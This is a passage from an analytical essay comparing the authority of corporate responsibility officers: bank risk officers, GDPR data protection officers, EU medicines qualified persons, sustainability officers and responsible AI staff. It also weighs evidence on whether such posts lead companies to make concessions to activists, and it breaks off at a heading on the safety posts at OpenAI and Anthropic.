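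These findings can both be true, because Ellul and Yerramilli compared banks with strong and weak risk management, while Pernell and her co-authors asked how CROs affected one kind of investment. The first study's evidence that strong CROs kept banks away from dangerous products also weakened between versions. In an earlier draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that banks with a high index held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives. In the 2012 version, the result for mortgage securities disappeared once they accounted for differences between the very largest banks and the rest, and they found no significant result for derivatives. If Pernell and her co-authors are right, independence from commercial targets is the most important test, because rank and access help little when the officer wants the same thing as the traders.

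Later work puts more weight on the board. *Risk governance* studied American bank holding companies after regulators raised standards. It found better headline performance at companies whose boards adopted formal practices for setting how much risk to take, and it also linked these practices to tail risk. The boards may have been responding to the regulators as much as to any officer.

### Data protection officers

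The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires a data protection officer at public bodies and at companies whose main business involves monitoring people, or handling sensitive data about them, on a large scale. Article 38 gives this officer unusual protection. The organization may not instruct her on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalize her for doing it. It must give her the resources and access to data she needs, involve her early in data protection issues, and let her report directly to the highest level of management. She may have other duties if they create no conflict of interest.

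Suppose a health insurer wants to set premiums using data from its customers' fitness trackers. It must first assess the risks to customers in writing and ask its data protection officer for advice. If she advises against the plan, the head of products may not order her to change her opinion, but he may reject it. She can then take her objection to top management, which can also reject it. 2017 guidance from European regulators recommends that the company record its reasons for rejecting her advice.

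If the insurer's own assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce, it must consult the data protection regulator before starting. The regulator normally has eight weeks to reply, can extend this by six, and can ban the use of the data. The officer may also contact the regulator herself. If nobody contacts the regulator, the insurer can go ahead, and the officer has no legal power to stop it.

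A data protection officer can advise and escalate but has no veto. Her strongest protection is against being dismissed for doing her job, but a company may say that it dismissed her for another reason. German law makes this much harder by allowing dismissal only for serious cause. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries may have such a rule, as long as it does not undermine the aims of the General Data Protection Regulation. The case involved a German company that had dismissed its officer and said that it was outsourcing her work.

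Organizations often fall short of the legal requirements for data protection officers. In January 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, reported on a joint exercise in which 25 authorities collected more than 17,000 replies from organizations and officers. The results were encouraging overall, but some officers had too few resources, conflicts of interest or no regular access to top management. Some organizations had not appointed an officer even though the law required one. In 2022 the Berlin regulator announced a fine of €525,000 against a company in an online retail group because its data protection officer also ran two firms that processed data for it, and so was supposed to check decisions he had made himself.

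This evidence concerns whether companies respect the officer's position, and is little evidence of whether people's data are safer as a result. Much of it comes from the organizations' own answers to questionnaires, and a company that had pressured its officer into silence would be unlikely to report it.

### Qualified persons

EU medicines law goes further. Under a directive of 2001, every company with a license to make medicines must have at least one *qualified person* permanently available. The job requires a degree in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry, and practical experience in making or testing medicines. Each batch needs this person's certification before anyone can sell it:

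1. The factory makes the batch and keeps it apart from stock that is ready for sale.
2. The laboratory tests it, and staff collect the production records, including anything that went wrong.
3. The qualified person checks that the company made and tested the batch according to the law and the terms on which regulators approved the medicine. She may rely on colleagues' work for parts of this, provided that the company has a sound quality system.
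4. If she is satisfied, she certifies the batch in a register and the company can release it.
5. If she is not, the batch stays where it is while staff investigate. The company may be able to correct the problem in an approved way, or it may have to destroy the batch.

The chief executive cannot lawfully order the sale of an uncertified batch of medicine. The chief executive could ask another qualified person to certify it, but that person would have to take responsibility for the certification. A qualified person also has a personal reason to refuse, because national authorities can suspend her for neglecting her duties.

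The directive does not forbid a company to dismiss a qualified person for refusing a batch, whereas Article 38 gives data protection officers this kind of protection. But her decision right makes up for much of the difference, because a company that dismisses its only qualified person cannot sell anything until it finds a new one. A project usually goes ahead if the data protection officer stays silent, but a batch stays in the warehouse until the qualified person signs for it. A qualified person under pressure can therefore hold back a batch by continuing not to sign, without having to confront the company.

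It is hard to tell how often qualified persons refuse to release a batch, because regulators do not publish a count. Government inspectors publish only their findings of serious non-compliance by manufacturers, in an EU database. A low count would be hard to interpret anyway, since it could mean that factories made few bad batches or that qualified persons released bad ones.

### Settled standards and new judgments

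A qualified person compares each batch with a specification that regulators approved before production began. If the limit for an impurity is 0.5% and the laboratory finds 0.9%, she does not have to persuade anyone that 0.9% is dangerous. Responsibility executives often have to make that kind of argument. An AI safety officer, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, may have to decide what an unfamiliar test result means for a model unlike any before it. Colleagues who want to release the model can disagree in good faith, and the officer's refusal then looks like a difference of opinion.

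A medicines factory also loses much less from a refusal. A plant that makes 200 batches of equal size a year loses 0.5% of its output when the qualified person refuses one. When Birch's officer vetoed the heater, the company lost the whole winter season. A qualified person's routine refusals therefore do not show that an officer with the same legal power would use it against the company's most important product of the year.

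Even a legal veto stops only the dangers that the standard covers. In July 2018 European regulators began recalling certain medicines containing valsartan, a treatment for high blood pressure, because the active ingredient from a Chinese supplier contained an impurity that probably causes cancer. The supplier had changed its manufacturing process in 2012, and the usual tests did not look for this impurity. Qualified persons had the power to refuse batches, but for years they certified those that met the specification because they had no information that gave them a reason to refuse. Derivatives posed a different problem for banks, which stronger decision rights for CROs would not have solved either. Derivatives had a short track record, and if Pernell and her co-authors are right, CROs misjudged them in the direction that was profitable.

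The comparison is more useful for the recurring parts of a responsibility executive's work. A CSO who checks factories against legal limits on discharges is doing something close to a qualified person's job, and her company could require her signature before a plant starts up. An AI developer can make some of its decisions more like this by settling in advance which test results will block a release, which leaves the officer less to argue about just before the launch. But, as with valsartan, the thresholds won't cover any danger that nobody thought to test for.

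For the cases that no threshold covers, the data protection officer is probably the closer model. She does not make the final decision, but the riskiest projects go to a regulator that can stop them. CSOs and AI safety officers usually have no outside body that must respond within weeks, so their objections go to the chief executive or the board. Much then depends on whether anyone there can judge a technical objection and has time to hear it. In the banks that Ellul and Yerramilli studied, the part of the index associated with lower tail risk in the crisis was having a risk committee that met often and included a director who knew finance.

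## What the officers themselves report about budget and influence

CSOs and responsible AI staff can describe how they get a colleague to change a plan and what happens when the colleague refuses, which company data do not show. But most surveys of CSOs come from firms that recruit them, advise them or run conferences for them, and these firms would not gain from finding that the post is useless.

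Weinreb Group received replies from 69 of the 193 CSOs on its list in 2026 (36%) and from 69 of 220 CSOs in its 2025 survey (31%). Deloitte's *2026 Chief Sustainability Officer Benchmarking Survey Report* (2026) covers 106 CSOs, but Deloitte does not state how many it invited, so the response rate is unknown. Trellis' *State of the Sustainability Profession 2026* (2026) covers more than 500 sustainability professionals at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Most respondents were Trellis' own readers and clients.

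In 2026, 80% of respondents to Weinreb Group's survey said that their budgets had grown or held steady since January 2025. This survey also misses officers whose companies abolished the post, because it covered only people who still had the title. The number of people with the title had fallen by 10% before the survey.

### Reporting lines

The surveys differ on how many CSOs report to the chief executive. Deloitte puts the share at 11% and Weinreb Group at 14%, which is about ten of its respondents. In *Elevating the CSO's Voice*, a survey by Egon Zehnder, another recruiter, the share is half. Part of the gap may come from CSOs who hold a second job. Egon Zehnder found that 71% of those with a combined role, such as head of human resources or external affairs, reported to the chief executive, compared with 38% of those who worked only on sustainability. These figures imply that a little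 over a third of its respondents had combined roles. A CSO who also runs human resources may report to the chief executive because of that job, not because of sustainability. But even the 38% for CSOs without a second job is far above Deloitte's 11%, so Egon Zehnder probably also surveyed more senior people.

Two of the executives Gelfand interviewed fit this pattern. Randy Burns, who runs sustainability, government affairs and communications at the bottle maker O-I Glass, reports to the chief executive. Peggy Brannigan, who works only on environmental sustainability at LinkedIn, reported to the chief financial officer until her team moved into the legal department.

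Direct reporting to the chief executive has probably become less common. Weinreb Group's figure was 33% as recently as January 2025. According to Morrison (2026), Trellis found a similar fall for sustainability teams, from 30% in 2024 to 18% in 2026, while the share reporting to finance doubled to 14%. Deloitte, however, found about the same share reporting to the chief executive in 2025 as in 2026.

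Figures for the share of CSOs on the executive team are even harder to reconcile. Only 18% of the CSOs Deloitte surveyed in 2026 sat on it, and their most common rank was vice president. Weinreb Group put the share at three quarters in 2023. A drop that large in three years is unlikely, especially since Deloitte's figure rose slightly from 2025. The two firms may have defined "executive team" differently.

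### Staff and money

Weinreb Group reports an average team size of 20, but a few companies with hundreds of staff can raise the average well above the typical team size. Deloitte's counts of sustainability staff have averages of 25 or more but medians below ten.

Deloitte also asked CSOs what share of their company's sustainability spending came from a budget they directly controlled. About three quarters answered either less than 25% or more than 75%, and the two groups were similar in size. Even CSOs who control a large share may depend on others for big projects. For capital projects, such as a new furnace or solar panels, 70% of CSOs said they relied mainly on the company's internal approvals for capital spending. Projects that need this approval compete with everything else the company could buy.

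Most CSOs have stable budgets, yet 57% of those who answered Weinreb Group's 2025 survey named budget and resource constraints among their biggest challenges. One explanation is that the work has grown, so a steady budget can leave less money for changing what the company does. In the same survey, 87% were spending more time on regulation and compliance than two years before. Deloitte found that CSOs had, on average, twice as many full-time staff working on reporting as on sustainable products and services. After salaries, their three largest spending categories were all related to data, measurement and reporting.

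The chief executive's attitude seems to matter a great deal to sustainability budgets. In Trellis's surveys since 2016, the margin by which companies raising these budgets outnumber those cutting them has risen and fallen closely with the margin by which favorable chief executives outnumber unfavorable ones. But there have been only six surveys, and the same people reported on both the budget and the chief executive. Some may call a chief executive dismissive because she cut their budget.

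Individual accounts illustrate how sustainability work depends on the chief executive's support. The CSO of an American manufacturer told Trellis that the company had had three chief executives since 2022. The first hoped to make his name through sustainability, the second cared more about practical results, and the third dismissed anything without a clear financial return. A former director at a German technology company said that the whole sustainability function disappeared after a chief executive committed to it left.

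This support has weakened since its peak. In Spencer Stuart's *License to Transform* (2022), another recruiter's survey, 91% of sustainability leaders said their chief executive actively supported their strategy. Trellis asked a different question and found that the share of chief executives who were at least modestly positive fell from 86% in 2022 to 67% in 2026.

### Authority and a company's stage

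Miller and Serafeim (2014), in the working paper *Chief Sustainability Officers: Who Are They and What Do They Do?*, linked the officer's authority to how far the company had committed itself to sustainability. They used interviews and a survey of 66 CSOs and people with similar duties in 27 industries. Gerdeman's *Who Is the Chief Sustainability Officer?* (2014) describes their three stages:

1. At the *compliance* stage, the company obeys regulations and perhaps lets volunteers run a recycling project. It usually has no CSO.
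2. At the *efficiency* stage, it looks for savings in energy, water and waste. It often appoints a CSO, who gathers responsibility in her own office and makes the business case for each change.
3. At the *innovation* stage, it changes its products or its business model. Ultimate responsibility for sustainability passes from the chief executive to the CSO, who then hands decision rights to other departments and holds them accountable.

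Serafeim said that very few companies had reached the third stage, and many seemed to stay at the second.

A CSO can gain authority while giving decision rights away. For example, a CSO might once have approved each new supplier herself. At the innovation stage, she might write the environmental standard and let the purchasing department apply it. She would approve fewer suppliers but influence the choice of all of them. An outsider could easily mistake her company for one that has spread the work so widely that nobody is responsible for it.

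The stages are a useful description, but they do not show what gives a CSO authority. Miller and Serafeim compared different companies, so they could not tell whether a single company passes through all three stages. A company that already wants to change its products may give its CSO more authority for that reason.

Weinreb Group's latest figures could be a sign of the third stage. In 2026, 42% of CSOs reported more sustainability staff outside their own function, while 28% reported more inside it. *State of Sustainable Business 2026* (2026), by BSR, a network that advises companies on sustainability, suggests the opposite. Finance, legal and IT departments worked more closely with the sustainability function than in 2016, while every other core business function had become less engaged. If companies were building sustainability into their products, the departments that design and make those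 products should be more involved. The pattern looks more like a return to compliance, although the 2016 and 2026 surveys may have covered different companies.

### Window dressing and what officers cannot know

Taylor and Eccles, in *The Evolving Role of Chief Sustainability Officers*, describe earlier CSOs as "stealth PR executives" who had almost no part in company strategy. David Larcker had a similar worry and asked whether the post was window dressing. Gelfand reports some of the signs that Larcker thinks help distinguish a key position from a merely nice-to-have one: more direct reports, more contact with the board, and sustainability work spread across the company.

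These signs suggest that the post has become more important. Ellen Weinreb told Trellis in 2023 that the average CSO had eight direct reports, twice as many as twelve years earlier. In her firm's 2026 survey, 88% of CSOs said that their board was at least as engaged with sustainability as before. But a board could hear from its CSO every quarter without changing any decisions. All these signs concern formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan would expect a company to add if it only wanted to look responsible.

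Questions about influence are more relevant, but the answers depend on who is responding. A majority of the CSOs Deloitte surveyed felt empowered to make major decisions about sustainability. In Sustainable Brands' *The CSO at an Inflection Point*, only 25% of respondents thought the CSO had significant influence over corporate strategy. Sustainable Brands, which runs conferences, surveyed 176 people in September and October 2025. Only 47 were CSOs, so most respondents were judging someone else's influence. Both results could be right, because a CSO may have full control of the emissions report but no say in where the company builds its next factory.

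Sustainable Brands concludes that some companies judge their CSOs on growth, profit margins and risk without giving them authority over the decisions that affect these results. If so, an officer may look ineffective because her job is badly designed.

Self-reports are most useful when officers describe how they work. Justina Lai, chief impact officer at Wetherby Asset Management, told Gelfand that her firm made social and environmental goals part of people's job descriptions and performance reviews, a detail no rating agency would record. But no officer can observe what her company would have done without her. When Lai joined in 2015, Wetherby's clients had about $130 million in impact investments, which aim at social or environmental benefits as well as profit. By 2023 they had nearly $1.4 billion. Gelfand credits Lai's efforts, but clients may have wanted such investments anyway, and Wetherby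 may have hired her because it expected the demand.

Asking colleagues does not solve the problem. Trellis' *What do businesses think of their CSOs?* (2015) describes a 2014 survey in which sustainability professionals at companies with a CSO were twice as likely as others to say that a CSO could have a very significant impact on strategy. They may have seen the benefits first-hand, or they may have thought well of the post because their employer had already chosen to pay for it. Many respondents at companies without a CSO could not answer.

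### Responsible AI staff without formal power

Researchers who interviewed responsible AI staff between 2019 and 2023 found that these staff had even less formal power than most CSOs. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied "ethics owners", the Silicon Valley employees whose job is to handle ethical problems with their companies' products. They argued that ethics owners had to work within three beliefs common in the industry: that the most talented people should decide, that problems have technical solutions, and that the market limits what a company can do. Where these beliefs hold, ethics owners can win support for a checklist for engineers more easily than for an objection to a profitable product.

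Rakova and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations. Many worked for companies that acted mainly in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity. The work often depended on individuals who took it on themselves and got little credit for it under the company's usual performance measures. They needed product teams to cooperate but had few ways to require it.

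*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, by Ali and colleagues (2023), explains why this kind of influence is so fragile. Their interviewees described companies where policy, practice and results were decoupled. Product teams organized their work around launches, so ethics had to compete with the release date. Companies rewarded what they could measure, and prevented harms are much harder to measure than new users. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships on which the work depended. An ethics specialist might spend months winning over a product manager who then moved, and have to start again with the replacement. Raising concerns was also personally risky, especially for people from marginalized groups.

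Since then, more organizations have given someone the job formally. In the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, by the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the software company Credo AI, 77% of respondents said that their organization was working on AI governance. Credo AI sells tools for this work, so it benefits if the work seems widespread. GlobeScan and BSR's *State of Sustainable Business* (2026) surveyed 124 professionals in April and May of that year and found that only about a third of their companies had formal governance for the environmental and social impacts of AI.

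CSOs do not seem to have filled the gap, since most of those in Deloitte's survey said their company's AI plans accounted for sustainability only somewhat or minimally. A company can also appoint an AI governance lead without giving them any power over a launch. The recent surveys therefore show that the work is more widespread, but they do not show that the obstacles Ali and colleagues found have gone away.

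### Whether informal influence is enough

Many officers think persuasion matters more than rank. In Weinreb Group's 2026 survey, 55% of CSOs named the ability to influence without authority as essential to their success, the most common answer. Burns told Gelfand that nobody can dictate sustainability. Brannigan starts by finding out what worries her colleagues and then asks them to help her work out a plan. Daniella Foster, a senior executive at the drug and chemicals company Bayer, told Sustainable Brands about brilliant technical experts who could not handle office politics and either left or ended up in a "watchdog role".

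The best argument for relying on persuasion is that it can work before there is anything to veto. Suppose Alder's officer had joined the heater's design team in the spring and asked for a better safety switch, which would cost 50 cents per heater, or $200,000 for 400,000 heaters. By October, stopping the launch would cost the winter's entire $12 million profit, 60 times as much. An officer with good relationships might well get the switch without a veto. Having a veto could even make this harder if engineers stopped showing early designs to someone who might later use them to block the product.

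The usual objection is that this influence disappears when a launch is urgent. The AI ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study had this problem, and CSOs report something similar. In Sustainable Brands' survey, 71% of respondents named short-term pressures that override long-term goals as a barrier, and 63% named limited support from executives. Lai's colleagues supported her work, but she said "it might not be at the top of their list".

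Early involvement also prevents only the problems people can foresee. If the heater's fault first appears in the final tests, the officer has to ask for the $12 million after all, and the goodwill she built up in the spring may not be enough to get it. An AI developer has the same problem when it finds out only after training what a model can do.

The officers who praise persuasion may also have rarely had to test it, because an officer who mostly proposes changes that save money will rarely find out whether she needs a veto. Burns said that nobody at O-I Glass disagrees with becoming more sustainable, because it cuts costs and makes the company more efficient. In Deloitte's survey, 76% of CSOs said that their teams created value through operational efficiency, and the same share said that they did so by managing regulatory risk.

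Informal influence may work partly because of formal power. If Birch's engineers know that their officer can stop the launch in October, they have a good reason to consult her in the spring, even if she has never used her veto. Everyone at Birch could then honestly tell an interviewer that the company relies on good relationships. To find out how much the veto contributes, researchers would have to compare officers with and without one in cases where the launch was urgent and acting on the objection would have been expensive.

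## Whether having such an officer predicts concessions to activists

Activists usually ask a company for something its managers had not planned to do, so their demands test an officer's influence better than projects that also save money. If these officers have much influence, companies that employ one should make more concessions than similar companies that don't. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015) came closest to testing this in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, but they counted board committees and published reports, not officers.

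### Committees and reports at 300 companies

McDonnell and her co-authors randomly selected 300 companies that had existed before 1990 and had appeared in the Fortune 500 at some point between 1993 and 2009. For each year, they recorded whether the company published a social responsibility report and whether its board had a committee for social responsibility, social policy, public policy or the environment. Over the period, the share with such a committee rose from about 13% to 28%, and the share publishing a report rose from almost zero to about 26%, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015).

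The researchers counted boycotts and shareholder proposals, also called resolutions. They searched news and press releases and found 210 boycotts, of which 22.4% ended in a concession. They took the proposals from the archives of a coalition of religious groups and investors that coordinates them. At the time, anyone who had held $2,000 of a company's stock for a year could ask for a vote on a social issue at its annual meeting. Such proposals hardly ever pass. Of 1,181 submitted to 250 large companies between 2006 and 2014, only four won a majority, and a company can usually ignore a proposal that passes. They are useful to activists mostly for the publicity and for what the company will offer to avoid a vote.

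A company can respond to a proposal in three ways. It can agree to act, in which case the sponsor withdraws the proposal. It can let the shareholders vote. Or it can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, for permission to leave the proposal off the ballot. McDonnell and colleagues turned these responses into a yearly score for *receptivity*. If V is the number of proposals a company received, P the number it agreed to and N the number it tried to exclude, the score is:

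- (P² − PN)/V² if P is larger than N
- (PN − N²)/V² if N is larger than P
- 0 if they are equal

The score runs from −1 for a company that fought every proposal to 1 for one that agreed to all of them. A company that received four proposals, agreed to three and tried to exclude one would score (9 − 3)/16, or about 0.38. A company kept its previous score in any year without proposals.

Unlike a simple count of concessions, this measure separates hostility from indifference, but it can miss a real change. Kellogg Insight reports that activist shareholders asked McDonald's in 2011 to replace its foam cups. The proposal failed, but the company began using paper cups in its American restaurants within two years. McDonnell and her co-authors would have scored the response as neutral because the proposal went to a vote.

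A withdrawal, by contrast, may mean only that the company has promised something. At least on climate, these promises do seem to lead to action. Ceres (2024), an advocacy group that coordinates climate proposals, found that companies had carried out most of the 66 commitments it examined, which followed proposals filed in 2021. Ceres has an interest in showing that the proposals work.

### What happened before and after

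Companies that faced more activism were more likely to adopt these structures. Each extra boycott or proposal raised the odds that a company would publish its first report the following year by about 16%, and the odds that it would set up a committee by about 26%. The result for reports is fairly weak, with a coefficient of 0.151 and a standard error of 0.080, which is significant at the usual 5% level only if one rules out in advance that activism could make reports less likely. When the researchers separated the two kinds of activism, proposals predicted reports and boycotts predicted committees. They suggest that a report reassures investors about risk, while a committee helps the company deal with angry outsiders. But in another model, both kinds of activism predicted committees.

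The new reports and committees could themselves have been concessions, which would make the argument circular. McDonnell and colleagues checked for this and found 194 proposals that asked for a report or for more detail in one, but only three companies published their first report in the year after such a request. No proposal asked for a committee.

The study used propensity score matching to pair each company that adopted a structure with a similar one that had not, giving 77 pairs for reports and 44 for committees. It then compared receptivity in the year before adoption with the year after, adjusting for factors such as size and news coverage.

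| Structure adopted | Change among adopters | Change among matched companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | +0.066 | −0.166 | 0.232 |
| Committee | +0.135 | −0.126 | 0.261 |
| Either | +0.085 | −0.147 | 0.232 |

All three differences are statistically significant and fairly large, at about half the standard deviation in receptivity across the sample. If a company never tries to exclude a proposal, its score is the square of the share of proposals it agrees to, so agreeing to half of them instead of none would raise the score by 0.25. The difference was still 0.212 four years after adoption.

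However, much of the difference arose because the matched companies became less receptive, while the adopters became only slightly more receptive. The committees and reports may have done more to keep companies from becoming more hostile to activists than to make them friendlier. That would still help campaigners, but it is a smaller change than the headline result suggests.

Selection is a problem here too. McDonnell and her co-authors illustrate their theory with Nike, which activists had long accused of using sweatshops. Nike set up a board committee and published its first responsibility report in 2001, and it later became one of the more receptive companies in retailing. But it had already adopted a code of conduct for its factories in 1999. Nike seems to have changed its mind before it created the committee, so the committee may explain little of its later receptiveness.

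The researchers looked for such a change of mind by testing whether companies' social responsibility ratings also rose when they adopted a committee or report. The ratings did not rise significantly, which is some evidence that these companies were not becoming more responsible in general. But the researchers had to estimate more than a quarter of the ratings because they were missing. A company could also decide to stop fighting its shareholders without doing anything a rating agency would notice.

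### What this says about officers

The study does not measure the effect of officers. A board committee consists of directors who may meet a few times a year, and a company can publish a report without giving anyone new powers. Few companies in the sample could have had a CSO by that title, since Weinreb Group counted only 29 CSOs two years after the data end.

An indirect connection is plausible. King told Kellogg Insight that a responsibility report can run to 200 or 300 pages and requires expertise the company did not have. The company therefore has to hire people, often former activists, who become "champions" of the cause inside it. If he is right, the report matters partly because of the staff hired to produce it, and a CSO might have a similar effect. But the researchers did not record whom the companies hired, so they could not test this.

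The result is more useful as evidence about symbolic structures in general. McDonnell and colleagues argue that companies adopt committees and reports to defend themselves, and that directors and outsiders can then use these to hold the company to its commitments. This argument fits the view that a post created for show can gain influence later, but fits less well with the idea that companies can keep such structures from affecting their decisions.

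A brief search found no study that isolates the effect of a CSO, or an equivalent officer, on concessions to activists. The closest studies cover negotiated withdrawals of shareholder proposals, and they tend to examine the shareholders. *Who Withdraws Shareholder Proposals and Does It Matter?* reports that sponsors withdraw proposals about social responsibility more often than those about corporate governance. Withdrawals are most likely when the sponsor is an influential shareholder, such as an institutional investor or a labor union, and less likely when insiders own more of the company. A company may therefore settle with a pension fund that holds a large stake but not with a small charity, whether or not it has a CSO.

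It is also hard to argue from trends over time that more CSOs mean more settlements. Carrier Management (2019) reported Ceres figures showing that the share of climate proposals withdrawn after a deal rose from 21% in 2015 to 36% in 2018 and 39% in 2019, while the number of CSOs was also rising. But Ballotpedia's *Shareholder proposal withdrawals drop to 10-year low (2024)* (2024) shows that withdrawals of all kinds then fell, while Weinreb Group's count of CSOs was near its peak. The two series are not directly comparable, because Ballotpedia counts withdrawals instead of giving them as a share and includes proposals from opponents of corporate social policies.

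The missing study would face two practical problems. Proxy Preview's *Letter From The Publisher* claims that nearly every major corporation now has a sustainability officer. That is far more than Weinreb Group's count suggests, but under a broad definition, few large companies may be without one to serve as a comparison. Researchers would then have to compare officers with different powers, and companies seldom disclose what those powers are.

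The other problem is that public records may omit the best settlements. *2023 Proxy Season Review* (2023) explains that data on proposals omit those that a shareholder submitted and then withdrew, unless one of the parties disclosed them. A dispute that an officer settled privately would not appear in the data either. If CSOs are good at settling disputes this way, a comparison based on public records would make them look less effective than they are.

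### Predictors that do not involve officers

Media attention is a much better established predictor. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King 2008) found that companies were more likely to concede to a boycott that received a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had already declined. King also hypothesized that companies with falling sales would concede more readily. According to the Kellogg School of Management, his data cover 133 boycotts between 1990 and 2005 that targeted 177 companies and were reported in national newspapers. About 25% of the boycotts produced a concession. The rate for all boycotts may be lower, since most unreported boycotts probably failed.

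The fall in share prices helps to explain why media attention leads companies to concede. On average, a company's shares fell by half a percent after the announcement of a boycott, and by 0.7% for each further day of national coverage. For a company worth $10 billion, half a percent is $50 million, which is more than many campaigners' demands would cost. But these figures may be out of date. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, King has since suggested that companies might do better to wait, because activists on both sides of politics now target so many companies that the public may not keep up.

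In McDonnell and colleagues' comparison of matched companies, the total number of news articles about a company had no significant relationship with its receptivity to activists. That total is not a measure of campaign coverage, since many of the articles would have been about earnings or new products, which give managers no reason to settle with activists.

The timing of a campaign also matters. Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith (2026), in *NGO Activism*, studied 2,500 NGO campaigns against American companies. Campaigns that coincided with the annual meeting got a lot of publicity but had little immediate influence. Campaigns that began before the meeting made shareholder proposals more likely to succeed, and the companies' environmental and social performance improved. This somewhat complicates King's result, since the most visible campaigns were not the most influential. Perhaps managers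 can still change their plans in the weeks before a meeting but can do little on the day itself.

A company's response also depends on the demand itself. Eesley and Lenox (2006), in *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, collected data on more than 600 actions over environmental issues in the United States between 1971 and 2003. They proposed that a company's response depends on power, legitimacy and urgency, which come from the particular combination of group, request and company. So the same group could succeed with one request and fail with another at the same company. Boston College's *What drives firm response to stakeholders?* reports that companies have responded more to wealthier groups, to issues the public considers legitimate, and to requests made to several companies at once.

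Cost should matter too, although it is harder to measure. In a formal model by Baron and Diermeier (2005), a campaign consists of a demand, a reward if the company meets it and a threat of harm if the company refuses. A company that cared only about money would concede when the demand cost less than the reward and the avoided harm combined. Suppose a change in packaging would cost $1 million, and managers expect a campaign to cost them $800,000 if they refuse. If an officer persuades them that the campaign would cost $1.2 million, they will concede. If the change would cost $10 million, the same argument will not change their decision.

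This suggests that officers make the most difference when a company could decide either way. If so, an average over all demands would understate their effect on some demands and overstate it on the most expensive ones.

The chief executive may matter more than any of these. *A CEO-Driven Process Model of Firm Responsiveness to Secondary Stakeholder Demands* (2026) proposes that chief executives' values and passion shape how companies respond, and notes that the main drivers "remain poorly understood". A chief executive who sympathizes with campaigners might both hire a CSO and grant more demands, which is the same selection problem as before.

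### How easier demands can create a false effect

A company whose officer has no influence can still have a higher concession rate if activists make easier demands of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies with and without an officer each receive 100 demands, and that all of them grant 60% of easy demands, such as publishing a figure, and 10% of hard ones, such as closing a plant. Whichever group receives more easy demands will then grant more demands overall.

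| | Cheap demands granted | Costly demands granted | All demands granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with an officer | 48 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 50 of 100 |
| Companies without an officer | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 20 of 100 |

The companies with an officer grant 50% of demands and the others 20%, although both groups treat each demand the same way. The officer could even be making companies less likely to grant a given demand. If the companies with an officer granted only half of the cheap demands and 5% of the costly ones, they would still grant 41% of demands overall, about twice the rate of the others.

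Activists choose the demand as well as the target, so a group that wants a success to show its donors may take a modest request to a company known for settling. McDonnell and colleagues' data contain a hint of this. Many of the proposals for disclosure were for additions to a responsibility report that the company already published, which often take only a few more pages. Climate proposals for disclosure are generally more likely to end in a negotiated withdrawal than those for changes to a company's operations.

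Comparing changes over time does not solve this problem. If publishing a report changes what activists ask for, a company's receptivity score will rise after its first report even if its managers are no more willing to make sacrifices. The study's matching has the same weakness. It made the companies similar before they adopted a report or committee, but activists could still make different demands of them afterward.

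The bias could also go the other way. A company that has already granted the easy demands may be left with only the harder ones, which would lower its concession rate. Activists may also seek out difficult companies. *Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017) argues that the most receptive and the most resistant companies are the most likely targets. In the 2015 study, the most resistant companies received an average of 1.46 social proposals a year, compared with 0.63 for the receptive ones. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to guess without knowing what the activists asked for. Researchers could largely avoid this bias by following a campaign that sends the same request to many companies in the same year.

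### Three ways an officer could matter

If companies with an officer do make more concessions, at least three mechanisms could explain why. Suppose campaigners want Alder, the heater company with the weak officer, to spend $2 million a year on having an independent laboratory test every new model.

The officer might give the campaigners someone to talk to, when otherwise they might write to the general address and get no answer. They might learn from her that Alder sets its budget in March and that the head of products worries about lawsuits, and so make their request in February and mention lawsuits. Fioretti and colleagues' result on timing makes this plausible. Such contact should help small groups most, since a large investor can already telephone the investor relations department. It also requires little authority, so if contact explains the effect, a junior officer who answers her email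 should do about as well as a senior one.

She might instead *argue their case* to her colleagues, as King's champions do. Her success should depend heavily on whether she meets the tests of authority, especially for expensive requests, which a mere contact person would be unlikely to win. Alder's officer reports to the head of communications, so she may never put the case to anyone who controls $2 million. The best evidence would be internal records of managers who first refused a demand and changed their minds after she intervened. Interviews are a poor substitute, though they can help researchers decide where to look. *Investors pushing for sustainability* draws on interviews with 40 investor relations staff, sustainability officers and board members about requests from investors. It reports that how urgent a company considers a request depends on whether the company intends to respond.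 If so, an officer may do most of her persuading before any activist gets in touch, and records of the campaign would not show this.

The third possibility is that she *offers something small to avoid something large*. She might propose an annual safety report costing $50,000, and the campaigners might accept it and drop their campaign. If they had filed a shareholder proposal and withdrew it in return, Alder's receptivity score would rise as much as if the company had agreed to the tests. Companies do try to deflect criticism in other ways. McDonnell and King found that companies facing boycotts publicize their good deeds, which dilutes the criticism without addressing it. McDonnell and colleagues also acknowledge that activists who work closely with a company's committee may become less radical, though they did not test this.

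Evidence is mixed on whether small concessions reduce later protest. strategy+business' *Sorting through Corporate Protest Tactics* describes research in which companies that had conceded to investors later faced fewer contentious shareholder votes. But for boycotts and the most extreme protests, earlier concessions made companies more likely to be targeted again. Investors may have stopped because the company had done what they wanted, or because they accepted too little.

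To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare the original demand with the settlement. If Alder's officer is defusing the campaign, the settlement should fall far short of the demand, and the company should keep selling heaters that no independent laboratory has tested. If she is winning the argument, the settlement should be closer to the demand than at similar companies without an officer, and the gap should widen again when she leaves, even if someone else takes over her correspondence.

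An officer may also do all of these things for the same campaigners. She might offer the safety report because it is all she can get this year, then use its figures next year to argue for the tests. Someone who looked only at the first year would conclude that she had offered the report to placate the campaigners.

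## The safety posts at OpenAI and Anthropic

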